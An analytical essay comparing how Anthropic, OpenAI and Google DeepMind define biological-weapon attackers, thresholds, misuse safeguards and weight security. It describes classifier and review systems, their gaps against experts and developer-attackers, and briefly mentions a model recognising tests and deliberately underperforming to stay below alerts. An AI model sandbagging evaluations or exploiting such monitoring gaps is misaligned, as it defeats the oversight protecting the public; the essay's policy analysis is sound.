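The rules for public users apply to the content of an answer, so a vaccine researcher and a terrorist who ask the same question should get the same reply. OpenAI trains the model to follow these rules and adds two automated checks. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model categorizes the answer and determines whether the user may see it. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning model caught about 84% of the content it should have blocked, but about a third of what it flagged should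 have been allowed. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to miss as little as possible.

With GPT-5, OpenAI took the same idea further in a training method called safe-completions, which teaches the model to be as helpful as it safely can. The training focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the user means well.

Judging content is the strongest part of OpenAI's plan because it depends less on describing the attacker correctly. OpenAI can block a dangerous answer even if it is wrong about the typical attacker's education. A user shouldn't gain anything by falsely claiming to be a doctor, and OpenAI can guard against experts without identifying which users are experts.

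Still, OpenAI has to assume a certain kind of reader when it decides which answers are dangerous. Its high-risk category covers "meaningfully uplifting assistance", and an answer that gives a novice that kind of help may add little to what an expert already knows. In June, OpenAI said it would give the public general answers that "support expert understanding" while leaving out enough detail "to prevent novice misuse". Experts can supply some of that detail themselves, so a general answer may be more useful to them than to novices. The rule therefore protects less well against expert attackers, although those who can fill in the details probably needed less help to begin with.

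The content rules are also narrower than the threshold, which covers chemical as well as biological weapons. The classifier and categories OpenAI described for ChatGPT Agent were for biology, much like Anthropic's first classifiers.

### Bans and trusted access

OpenAI scans conversations with ChatGPT Agent for signs that someone is trying to create a biological threat. Specialists review the worrying ones, and OpenAI bans the users responsible. It also tries to stop them from returning under other accounts, and in extreme cases it may notify law enforcement. To test this process, OpenAI ran two days of its red-teamers' conversations through it. Every active tester was queued for human review, and staff banned all their accounts.

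Bans work well against the attacker OpenAI expects, a novice who has to ask questions for weeks and so gives reviewers many chances to notice him. They would be less effective against an expert who needs only one or two answers.

Under its trusted access programme, OpenAI planned to give approved customers in fields such as biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted model, after reviewing their intended use and their biosafety and security controls. Most of these users will presumably be experts, so the programme opens the high-risk category to people with the same skills as the attacker on the expert pathway. A malicious employee of an approved laboratory would be well placed to misuse the model. OpenAI acknowledged that the safety of the whole system would depend partly on how well the programme worked, but it judged the risk minimal because the conditions and vetting would be strict.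 Without a programme of this kind, the content rules would also deny detailed help to scientists who develop vaccines and treatments.

### Two reasons for one precaution

OpenAI gave different reasons for treating ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as High. For ChatGPT Agent, it said that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High. It believed that although "each recent increase in capability may appear minor", these increases could together take a model over the threshold.

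For example, a threshold might be set at 50 points on a test whose scores could each be off by five. If four successive models score 38, 41, 44 and 47, each gain is smaller than the margin of error, so a company that looked only at the latest gain might see no reason to act. But the fourth model scored nine points higher than the first, and its true score could already be above 50.

Three weeks later, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5's reasoning model "remains on the cusp" and that it was applying the High label "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates". Its main reason was thus to prepare for a more capable version, whereas it had applied the label to ChatGPT Agent because of what an attacker might be able to do with the released model.

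Readiness is a sensible reason to keep safeguards running. It would be odd to drop them in August and restore them after an autumn update, and the staff who review suspicious accounts need practice. But applying the label for readiness makes it less informative. Someone who sees it on GPT-5 learns that OpenAI wanted to be prepared, and little about how likely the company thought a novice was to get dangerous help from the model.

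### Developers and their users

GPT-5 was also the first model treated as High that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets other companies build its models into their products. A ChatGPT account holder is normally the person asking the questions, but a developer with an API account may pass on questions from thousands of people whom OpenAI cannot identify. OpenAI therefore described "two classes of actors", developers and their end users, and admitted that it can be hard to tell which of them is seeking dangerous information.

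If one user of a study app for biology students asks for help with a weapon, cutting off the company that runs the app punishes all the other users, while doing nothing leaves the attacker free to continue. OpenAI's solution was a safety identifier, a label that a developer can attach to each request to show which user it came from. OpenAI can then hold back answers to a suspicious user until its monitor has checked them, or ban only that user. The label was optional at first. If OpenAI saw repeated requests for harmful biological information, it would recommend that the developer use the label, and it might withdraw access if the developer declined.

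The label offers little protection when the developer is the attacker, because he controls what goes into it. To catch such developers, OpenAI looks for signs that they are trying to get around its safeguards, and it can suspend their accounts. It may also require payment or identity details before granting access to the model. OpenAI has agreed not to keep the model's answers for some customers. It still screens those answers for harmful content, but its reviewers presumably have less to examine when they investigate.

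Either of these two roles could be filled by a novice or an expert. A developer may know nothing about biology, while the person using his app could be a virologist. OpenAI usually defends against a persistent attacker by noticing his pattern of questions and banning him, which works only if it can tell which questions are his.

### Thieves without a description

OpenAI says much less about people who might steal its models. In both system cards, it mentions keeping "adversaries" from stealing model weights. It also mentions the risk that a "bad actor" could steal a helpful-only version. In its framework, OpenAI adds that these adversaries may be "external and internal". It does not say in any of these documents whether it expects to stop a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service or an engineer who already has access to the weights.

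The omission matters because neither the content rules nor the bans would apply to a stolen model. OpenAI describes its defences, which include strict limits on access, controls on data leaving its systems, a programme for spotting insider threats and regular outside audits. But it is hard to judge these defences without knowing which thieves they are meant to stop. Anthropic's list of thieves has questionable exclusions, but readers can find and question them because the list exists. OpenAI named no exclusions, so it did not have to argue that some thieves would be harmless, but it also gave outsiders no standard for judging whether its security had failed.

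### The same novice in 2026

OpenAI's description of the novice has hardly changed since. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026 to show how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union, sorts CBRN risks into three tiers. Tier 2 repeats the definition of High, with the same novice and the same 2021 baseline, and Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement of the document that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

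How the tiers treat experts is less clear. Tier 1, the lowest, includes a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts". Read literally, this puts any lowering of barriers for experts among the mildest risks, although in 2025 OpenAI had been worried enough about help to experts to guard against it before a launch. The phrase may refer only to slight help, but then no tier covers a model that gives an expert substantial help with a known threat.

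The governance framework also covers the risk of much smaller attacks, in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. A novice would need far less capability to do that than to kill or gravely injure thousands. OpenAI nevertheless did not change the threshold's wording.

OpenAI has also continued the precaution, though it describes it inconsistently. The overview of risk assessments in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, states that the model "reaches" the High level in biology and chemistry. The detailed assessment is more cautious. Astra passed OpenAI's warning level on three of four tests, two of which may have become too easy to be informative, and OpenAI concluded that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High". It added that laboratory studies of how much AI helps people might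 still change this conclusion. So more than a year after ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had not settled whether its best public model could give a novice the help that its definition describes.

In the same assessment, OpenAI links its High threshold to novices and known threats, and its Critical threshold to experts with novel threats or to a model that needs no human help. Neither threshold covers an expert who wants help with a known threat. OpenAI found that Astra had not reached Critical in biology.

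However, OpenAI now pays more attention to who is asking. It trained Astra to be able to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, so two members of the public may get different answers to the same question. It has also expanded access for people it trusts. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) covers GPT-Rosalind, from April 2026, and Rosalind Biodefense, a programme for trusted developers that followed in May.

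## Google DeepMind: attackers with few resources

Google DeepMind describes the attacker in its threshold by resources, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI describe theirs mainly by education. A model reaches CBRN Uplift Level 1 if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" (laboratory procedures) and thereby bring about "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". Google DeepMind compares this attacker with one who has textbooks and a search engine but no generative AI.

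This wording comes from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), the policy in force when the company released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The corresponding category in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) covered only biosecurity.

Measuring resources is sensible because a would-be attacker has to obtain restricted tools and materials, as Google DeepMind pointed out, and a degree provides neither. A description based on resources can also cover people who lack different things, such as a trained biologist without a laboratory. Unlike Anthropic's 2025 wording, Google DeepMind's threshold also included the size of the harm, so a model that helped someone make a weapon too weak to kill many people would not reach it.

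### What "low-resourced" could mean

Google DeepMind does not define "low-resourced" in the Deep Think model card. The glossary it added to its framework in April 2026 covers models, thresholds and safeguards, but not attackers. The term could mean that an attacker is short of money, equipment, skill or helpers.

Which attackers count as low-resourced depends on whether "resources" means money or skill. A retired microbiologist living on a small pension counts only if it means money, and a rich sect without a single scientist counts only if it means skill. An engineering student with a part-time job counts in both cases.

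Google DeepMind's documents give mixed evidence on whether a "low-resourced" actor lacks skill or money. Describing tests by outside groups, the company wrote that its models often lacked the consistent, verified detail that such an actor would need, and that Deep Think sometimes made errors only an expert would notice. Those errors are a bigger problem for someone who lacks skill than for someone who lacks money. But in the table of thresholds where it used "low-resourced" for CBRN, the company also wrote of "individuals with limited expertise" who can already carry out some cyberattacks, which suggests that the two phrases mean different things.

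When Google DeepMind later tested Gemini 3 Pro, the model that followed the 2.5 family, it varied the attackers' "resource levels" and their equipment as separate items. This suggests that "resources" means more than equipment. None of these clues shows whether the attacker works alone.

Google DeepMind probably means an attacker who lacks several kinds of resources at once. Such an attacker would be much like OpenAI's novice or Anthropic's graduate, and it would be unclear whether the sect and the microbiologist count as attackers with few resources.

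### An alarm below the critical level

Under version 2.0, Google DeepMind regularly tests its most powerful models and also tests any model that might be an exceptional advance on earlier ones. It ran the full set of tests on Deep Think because the model differed so much from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had already tested.

The company calls these tests early warning evaluations. Their alert threshold is below the critical level, and a model that reaches the threshold may reach the critical level before the next round of testing. The gap between the threshold and the critical level has to be at least as large as the progress models make between rounds.

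Suppose the critical level is 100 points on some scale and models gain up to 15 points between rounds of testing. An alert at 85 gives enough warning. If progress speeds up to 25 points a round, a model could score 84 without triggering the alert, and its successor could score 109. The company would have to lower the alert to 75 or test more often, and its policy allows for both.

Google DeepMind based its CBRN alert decision for Deep Think mainly on the judgement of fifteen experts who probed the model, combined with the model's general capabilities. The CBRN alert does not depend on a single score.

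Once a model reaches the alert threshold, Google DeepMind studies how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which a senior internal body must approve. If the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may involve only further testing. Most plans will include safeguards against misuse and theft. If no adequate safeguards are available, the company may pause the model's release or even its development.

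### What the company found in Deep Think

On 1 August 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think had "enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to reach the alert threshold. The model gave more help than earlier Gemini models, but only in some stages of some routes to a weapon. Its answers were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate, but did not reliably get an attacker past all the main obstacles.

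Deep Think had also reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had before it, but the company concluded that Deep Think was below the critical level for that risk.

Anthropic and OpenAI dealt with similar doubts by assigning a level as a precaution. Google DeepMind assigned no level and wrote in its table of results that more evaluation was needed to determine whether Deep Think had reached CBRN Uplift Level 1.

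This has an advantage, because a company that has already placed a model at a level has less reason to find out whether the model belongs there. Anthropic, for instance, stopped running human trials on models that would get ASL-3 protections anyway. The drawback is that an alert commits Google DeepMind to less. Anthropic wrote its ASL-3 standards in advance, whereas Google DeepMind draws up a plan in response to each alert.

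The practical result was still much the same, because the public got a model with extra safeguards against weapons work. The company also prepared a safety case, an argument that the safeguards had reduced the risk far enough. Google DeepMind required one only for models that had reached a critical level, so in this respect it treated Deep Think as though it had reached one. By November 2025 the company had a name for models like this, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", which brought its practice closer to that of its two competitors.

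### Safeguards for the steps where he gets stuck

To decide what the safeguards had to stop, Google DeepMind's specialists and outside partners worked out how attackers with few resources might try to cause mass casualties. In each scenario they looked for bottlenecks, steps that are both highly complex and crucial to success. The company then asked whether a model could get the attacker past them. Because it started from one kind of attacker, its list of bottlenecks should include problems that only poorly equipped people face, which OpenAI's method could miss.

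Google DeepMind's first defence is to stop the model from giving answers that would materially help with an attack. It does this through both the model's own behaviour and the system around it, and it limits how much each user can ask. An automated process also reviews how people use the model and passes suspicious exchanges to human reviewers, including CBRN specialists. In egregious cases, the company can disable the account. Red teams test these defences with universal jailbreaks and jailbreaks that work only for a particular question.

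The reviews happen after the user has received an answer, so they can be slower and more thorough than a filter that works while the user waits. Google DeepMind uses what it learns from them to improve the filters. Like OpenAI's bans, the reviews work best against someone who needs many exchanges over a long period, and Google DeepMind expects that a weapon-maker would need them.

Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case before launch. The company did not publish the safety case, and it withheld the details of its threat models to prevent misuse. Outsiders therefore know that the safeguards focus on the steps where an attacker with few resources would get stuck, but not which steps those are or what the attacker lacks.

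The experts may have protected different steps depending on whether they imagined an attacker short of money or one short of skill. The student might be unable to afford a machine that the sect could buy. The sect might spend months trying to understand a failed experiment that the microbiologist could fix in an afternoon.

### The thief on RAND's scale

Google DeepMind uses a scale from RAND, an American research institute, to describe security against the theft of model weights. At each higher security level (SL), a developer should be able to stop a more capable kind of thief.

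| Level | Thief it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who take opportunities as they find them |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for a model at CBRN Uplift Level 1, and it reported in August 2025 that its security was already aligned with SL2. Its framework therefore did not require stronger protection for Deep Think's weights, even if the model had reached the critical level. The company uses "aligned" to mean that it follows RAND's goals and principles, but not necessarily every measure RAND lists. SL2 is less demanding than Anthropic's standard, which covers organised criminals.

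Google DeepMind justified SL2 on the grounds that attackers with few resources were unlikely to pose much of a threat of stealing the weights, though it acknowledged that a leak could be "highly damaging". That is probably true, since someone who struggles to equip a laboratory will also struggle to break into Google. But the argument has the same weakness as Anthropic's exclusions, because a more capable thief could pass the weights on to such an attacker.

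The company makes a better argument in the same document, where it presents its security levels as minimums for the whole industry and says they would do little good if only some developers adopted them. A thief who finds Google's model well protected could steal a similar one elsewhere. This is a reason for developers to agree on a standard, but it does not show that SL2 is high enough.

### A wider attacker and a different measure of harm

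Google DeepMind has revised its framework twice since it released Deep Think. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) appeared about seven weeks after the launch, and *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) followed in April. Both keep the comparison with a world without generative AI.

| Version and threshold | Attacker | Harm | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, critical level | Low-resourced | Substantially greater ability to cause a mass casualty event | SL2 |
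| 3.0, critical level | Low to medium resourced | Additional expected harm at severe scale | SL2 |
| 3.1, critical level | Low to medium resourced | Additional expected harm at severe scale | SL2+ |
| 3.1, tracked level | Low to medium resourced | Material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm | None specified |

Version 3.0 also counts help to somewhat better-equipped attackers, and the help no longer has to involve scientific protocols. On their own, these changes should make the critical level easier to reach, but the company also changed the measure of harm, which could make it harder to reach. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's announcement of the new version, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that they had "sharpened" the definitions to identify the threats that call for the strictest treatment.

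Suppose a model triples an attacker's chance of killing 1,000 people, from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. Under the old wording, that could well count as a substantial increase in his ability. If "expected harm" has its usual statistical meaning, the new wording refers to the number of deaths the model adds on average, which here is 0.2 per attempt, or one for every five attempts. The framework does not give the figure needed to decide whether that is harm "at severe scale".

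The new threshold is closer to one based on the likelihood and severity of harm, a kind that the Frontier Model Forum judged hard to apply. Google DeepMind met the same difficulty. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's estimates of harm as "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data, but the company thought them good enough to show which scenarios deserved most attention. The threshold also refers to "reference scenarios" that the framework does not describe, so outsiders now have less information than they did under the old wording.

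### The verdict on Deep Think

The Gemini 3 Pro report, published in November 2025, said further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think did not reach CBRN Uplift Level 1, a question the company had left open in August. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach that level either, and was below even the alert threshold, but the company kept safeguards in place as a precaution. The model could save an attacker time, but it generally did not give instructions that were novel, complete and detailed enough to make the attacker much more capable.

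Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on some biology tests, yet Deep Think had set off an alert in August and Gemini 3 Pro did not set one off in November. Google DeepMind explained that under version 3.0 it looked more directly at the harm a model might add in the real world and less at capability in isolation. That change is reasonable, since a model can answer hard questions without giving an attacker anything he could use. But the two models were judged by different standards, so comparing their results gives little evidence about whether the danger had fallen.

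The report also leaves unclear whether the company judged Deep Think by the definition in force at its release or by the new one, and a model could meet one but not the other. The company did at least reach a conclusion within four months, while OpenAI was still undecided about its best public model in September 2026. The main benefit of keeping the warning separate from the conclusion is that Google DeepMind could act on its doubts in August without having to defend or withdraw a label in November.

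### Smaller attacks and stronger thieves

Version 3.1 kept the definition of the critical level and added a lower threshold, which the company calls a tracked capability level. The new threshold covers the same attackers but less destructive attacks. In an update to their announcement, Flynn and colleagues described it as a way to spot "less extreme risks sooner". It helps fill a gap in version 3.0, under which a model could make serious attacks more likely without reaching any CBRN threshold, as long as the harm was not severe.

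At the tracked level, the company must still judge the remaining risk acceptable before release, but it doesn't have to prepare a safety case. Unlike OpenAI, it gives no figure for where severe harm begins.

Google DeepMind also raised its recommended security for the critical level to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced outsiders who do not work for a state. Possible measures include background checks, a team that watches for insider threats, and exercises in which testers imitate well-resourced hackers. The company still gives its old reason for modest security, that the people a model would help most are unlikely to be formidable thieves, although it now recommends protection against thieves far more capable than those people.

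The new version also lets the company change the alert threshold as part of its response plan if a model triggers an alert but turns out to be far from the critical level. Adjusting an alert that triggers too early is sensible, but a later model could then stay below the new threshold despite being more capable than the one that triggered the alert.

The company has since applied both thresholds to its newest generation of models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assesses the model separately against the critical and tracked levels for CBRN. It also considers whether the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. A model that did so could stay below the early-warning alert while being able to help an attacker.

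*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced another Gemini 4 model on 10 November, for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Google DeepMind's November 2025 conclusion applies to Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, and does not show that the Gemini 4 models are also below the critical level. Under version 3.1, each new frontier model needs its own assessment before its first general release, and a later version of the model needs another if its new abilities could undermine the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

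## Which attackers each account covers and which it leaves out

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all worried about someone who could not make a biological weapon unaided but might be able to with a model's help. Their definitions differ enough that an attacker can fit one company's and not another's. The table compares the policies in force when each company released its model.

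| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker lacks | Specialised training, but not money | Training beyond a "basic relevant technical background" | Resources of an unstated kind |
| Harm in view | A CBRN weapon, with no minimum number of victims | A known biological or chemical threat, in a framework about severe harm | A mass casualty event |
| Baseline | Online resources of 2023 | Tools of 2021 | No generative AI |
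| Experts | Only in teams, under the higher CBRN-4 threshold | Expert pathway for known threats, Critical threshold for novel ones | Not mentioned in the threshold |
| States | Moderately resourced programmes, under CBRN-4 | No threshold of their own | Not mentioned in the threshold |
| Thieves | A list of groups, up to untargeted state campaigns | "External and internal adversaries" | Opportunistic professional hackers (SL2) |

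Anthropic's short definition of its attacker mentions only education, but an appendix to the same policy adds money and time. To judge uplift, Anthropic compares what attackers could do with and without the model, assuming they "have funding and up to one year of time to invest" but start with no specialised expertise. Google DeepMind's attacker may have expertise but lack funding.

OpenAI defines its novice by training but considers cost elsewhere. Its framework tracks a risk only if the outcome is new, meaning that existing tools did not already make it possible at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker. An old kind of attack can therefore count as a new risk when someone with less money becomes able to carry it out.

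The baselines also differ, though this probably matters less. Chatbots could already explain basic biology in 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would count that help as uplift because their baselines exclude such chatbots. Anthropic's baseline, the "online resources" of 2023, might include them, in which case Anthropic would count only the help that newer models add.

### Five invented attackers

Once a company turns on the safeguards for a threshold, they apply to almost everyone, so a classifier that blocks an answer for a student also blocks it for a professor. Leaving an attacker out of the threshold's definition therefore matters most when a model would help that attacker before it would help the people the definition includes.

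OpenAI would call a biology graduate who works in a shop and has little money a novice, since her degree is a relevant background. Google DeepMind would call her low-resourced if the term refers to money, and perhaps also if it refers to skill. She has the education in Anthropic's definition but not the funding it assumes, so a model might help her less than it would help the attacker Anthropic describes. In June 2025 OpenAI described access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one, and that barrier is higher for someone who is poor.

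A rich group that includes engineers and accountants but no biologists fits Anthropic's assumptions almost perfectly, because it has money and basic STEM backgrounds but no specialised expertise. OpenAI would probably count the engineers as novices, because it recruited similar people to act as novices. Google DeepMind's definition excludes the group if "low-resourced" refers to money. None of the companies explains whether a group that could hire a biologist still counts as lacking expertise.

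The definitions all leave out a group made up only of accountants, because it would have less training than any of the definitions requires. This omission is harmless, because a model able to guide the accountants could presumably guide engineers too, and would already have crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's assumptions thus fit the rich group better than the poor graduate, while Google DeepMind's label fits the graduate better. This difference could affect which models trigger safeguards. A model that teaches science very well but is useful only to people with a well-equipped laboratory could cross Anthropic's threshold without helping a poor attacker enough to cross Google DeepMind's. A model that teaches badly but is very good at stretching a small budget could cross Google DeepMind's threshold while adding little for the well-funded attacker Anthropic assumes. Real models tend to improve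 at many things at once, so such a clean split is unlikely, but the two companies could still reach their thresholds at different times.

Anthropic's CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 thresholds both leave out a trained virologist who acts alone and wants help with a known pathogen. He already has the expertise that the CBRN-3 attacker lacks. CBRN-4 does involve trained biologists, but Anthropic defined it as helping a team with the skills of newly qualified PhDs to approach the abilities of a world-class state weapons programme, which is a larger operation than his. OpenAI did prepare safeguards against him under its expert pathway, although his gains would not lead it to rate a model High.

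Whether Google DeepMind's account covers him depends on his resources. He may be low-resourced if he has lost his job and laboratory, but he probably isn't if he still has them. The company says that mostly only people with a doctorate and many years of experience could ask or answer some of its test questions, so its testing did reveal something about what Deep Think could offer him.

An employed virologist may not need to get past the safeguards, because his employer may qualify for the looser access that Anthropic and OpenAI reserve for vetted customers. Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, praised OpenAI's precautions but asked what vetting would give qualified researchers access and keep the system secure. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in the research review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, treat insiders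 as a separate danger because they can bypass checks that stop outsiders.

Anthropic's CBRN-4 threshold covers a state weapons programme if it has moderate resources and expert teams. OpenAI associates its High threshold with non-state terrorism, but a government scientist who wanted a novel weapon could be the "expert" in its Critical threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold does not obviously cover states. States gain least relative to what they can already do, which is a fair reason to deal with them at a higher level or not at all. But Chan and colleagues point out that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialist staff, private data and advanced laboratories.

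The last attacker is a criminal gang that has no interest in biology and wants the model weights to sell or hold for ransom. Anthropic includes organised criminals in its list of thieves. Google DeepMind's SL2 is a standard for stopping weaker thieves, and OpenAI does not specify which thieves it means.

Even Anthropic's list does not settle whether it promised to stop a criminal gang from stealing the weights by threatening an engineer who has access to them. The list includes organised criminals but excludes employees with that access, and this theft involves both. Anthropic did consider the coercion of employees when it worked out how thieves might attack.

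### Beginners or skilled people

All three companies built their 2025 thresholds around people who lack something they would need to carry out a biological attack. The virologist, who lacks very little, may be more dangerous than any of these people.

The first reason to concentrate on beginners is that there are many of them. Anthropic justified its CBRN-3 safeguards by saying that a model at that level "could greatly increase the number of actors" capable of such damage, and that it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. Beginners also have more room to improve than people who could complete most of a project unaided. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the evidence on AI risks, describes how a model might help users improve by combining complex information that is already online, interpreting it and tailoring the advice to what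 they want to do.

The argument for concentrating on experts is that they can use a model's help even when it is incomplete, as it usually is. Seven specialists who tried a helpful-only version of ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI expected it to particularly help graduate students and researchers from other disciplines who already had laboratory experience and judgement. The model still gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced user back by months and cost thousands of dollars. A more skilled user would notice more of these mistakes. Yet the specialists thought the real threat would come from a "resourceful novice" who was willing to persist, who is closer to Anthropic's funded beginner than to the virologist.

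The ability to spot mistakes matters less when the model makes fewer of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needs twenty answers and each has a 5% chance of containing a serious error. A beginner who notices none of the errors has about a 36% chance of finishing the project without one. An expert who catches four errors out of five has about an 82% chance. If a later model makes errors only 1% of the time, the beginner's chance rises to 82% and the expert's to 96%.

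The expert stays ahead, but the beginner gains far more from the better model. On these assumptions, early models mostly help experts, and later ones increasingly help beginners. A company that waits for clear evidence that models help beginners would act too late against experts. If it planned only for experts, it would be unprepared when the danger soon spread to many more people.

The calculation covers only mistakes in written answers. It assumes that anyone with twenty correct answers could act on them. People who worry about beginners and people who worry about experts disagree most about that assumption.

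### Three attacks from before chatbots

These accounts can be partly checked against past cases, although few groups or individuals have tried to use biological weapons and fewer have hurt anyone. Three cases come up often.

| Case | Skill | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, Oregon, 1984 | Medical staff, led by a nurse | A wealthy commune | 751 people ill, no deaths |
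| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, 1990–1995 | Science graduates, some with postgraduate training | Hundreds of millions of dollars | No known deaths from its biological attacks; its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured thousands |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | A career army microbiologist, according to the FBI | A salary and his employer's laboratory | 5 people dead, 17 ill |

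The Rajneeshees made restaurant customers sick in the hope of influencing a local election. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax case died in 2008 before trial, and a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from. Conclusions about skill drawn from the case therefore depend on the FBI having identified the right man.

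If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters, the deadliest of the biological attacks came from the person with the most training and the least money. Aum Shinrikyo had a fortune and several scientists, but its biological programme failed, and it killed people with a chemical weapon instead. These cases support the concern about experts and suggest that money doesn't make up for a lack of the right skills. They also suggest that a science degree may not be enough, which is somewhat reassuring about the graduate attacker Anthropic describes.

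But these people all acted without AI, so the record is bound to over-represent attackers who needed little help or settled for a modest weapon. An army anthrax specialist would probably have gained little from a chatbot. His case shows that experts can be dangerous, but uplift is how much *more* dangerous a model would make them.

Aum is the more worrying precedent because it had money, time, education and a wish to kill. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, cites Aum to argue that similar groups could do far more damage with an AI model guiding them step by step. That follows if Aum's main problem was a lack of knowledge, but better advice might have changed less if the problem was careless laboratory work or the disorder of a secretive cult.

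The table includes no lone beginner, which is just as hard to interpret. Beginners may have failed, or never tried, because they lacked knowledge that a model can now supply, or because they lacked practical skill, which is harder to learn from a screen. Three cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

The cases are more useful for checking the definitions. Aum, one of the best-known terrorist groups ever to seek biological weapons, resembled the funded group in Anthropic's assumptions, although its best-trained members may have had too much expertise to qualify. Aum was not short of money, so if "low-resourced" refers to money, Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold left it out. The change to "low to medium resourced" that September may not have been enough to include it.

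The Rajneeshee nurse had a relevant technical background, so she would have been a novice by OpenAI's definition. But her attack fell far short of the thousands of deaths or grave injuries that OpenAI counts as severe harm. So did the anthrax letters, and most of the thousands hurt in Tokyo were not gravely injured. Anthropic's threshold has no such minimum. Google DeepMind refers to a "mass casualty event", which could include 751 people with food poisoning, though the company may have meant something much worse.

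### Who gains most, according to researchers

Biosecurity researchers have proposed several answers that do not simply choose between beginners and experts. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that AI was lowering some barriers for both groups. Models could write technical plans that surpassed those of experts with doctorates, but how useful the plans were to a novice remained uncertain. An October update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), reported much the same and also described a significant debate about whether current models would substantially help realistic attackers.

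One reason for the mixed answers is that different AI capabilities help different people. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report that applies a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, sorts attackers by skill and facilities. Experts expected one AI capability it covers to give considerable help to fairly capable groups and highly skilled individuals, and another to help novices as well. The report's novices know less biology than an undergraduate and have only basic equipment at home, so both Anthropic's funded graduate and the biology graduate in the shop would rank above them.

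Chan and colleagues suggest that the largest gains may go to people with intermediate expertise. Someone with basic university training in biology can ask more precise questions than a complete beginner and is better at judging the answers. Experts from a neighbouring field can use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. Experts in the field itself are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than a new ability. OpenAI's seven specialists had reached a similar view of graduate students and researchers from other disciplines.

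If this is right, Anthropic and OpenAI set their thresholds at roughly the right level of education but defined the field of study too loosely. A biology graduate and a mechanical engineer both have a basic STEM background, but a model might help the biologist a great deal while the engineer still struggled to ask the right question. OpenAI's stand-ins for attackers are non-biologists, so trials with them could miss help that a biology graduate would already be getting.

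Group size also matters. Chan and colleagues expect a lone attacker to gain mainly information and troubleshooting, and to remain limited by what he can do himself. An organised group can divide the work and share equipment, so it can more easily turn the same information into a working project. Of the three thresholds, only Anthropic's mentions groups, and it treats them the same as individuals. The review recommends measuring uplift separately for each kind of user, instead of testing one population and applying the result to everyone.

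The main objection to fears about beginners is that laboratory work is hard. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) identifies the skill needed for complex procedures as one of the main barriers for novices, and describes a large gap between using a model to design a threat and producing it. Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* add that equipment and regulated materials are hard to get. A working virologist already has the skill and the equipment. The rich group could buy equipment but could not, at least directly, buy experience in using it.

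In an analysis described by Chan and colleagues, other researchers reply that people have overstated the importance of tacit knowledge, because current models can give accurate guidance through difficult laboratory work. The October 2025 update raises a different possibility, that partly automating research could spread skills that only specialists used to have. An experiment can still fail even with accurate guidance, so the reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it.

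Outsiders cannot determine from public information which group of attackers is the most dangerous in the long run. The *International AI Safety Report* explains that governments and companies keep much of the evidence about malicious actors and their technical difficulties confidential, and that testing is often illegal. A company can still act sensibly by watching for whichever group a model starts to help first. The arguments so far suggest that this will be people with some laboratory training. A threshold based on whether a model helps engineers may therefore come too late, even if complete beginners turn out to be the larger danger.

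### Three standards for thieves

The companies differ more about who might steal their models than about who might use them to make biological weapons. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the RAND study behind Google DeepMind's security levels, counts 38 distinct ways to attack a developer. The attackers in the study range from opportunistic criminals seeking money to well-funded state operations. Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose different points on that range, and OpenAI did not publicly choose one.

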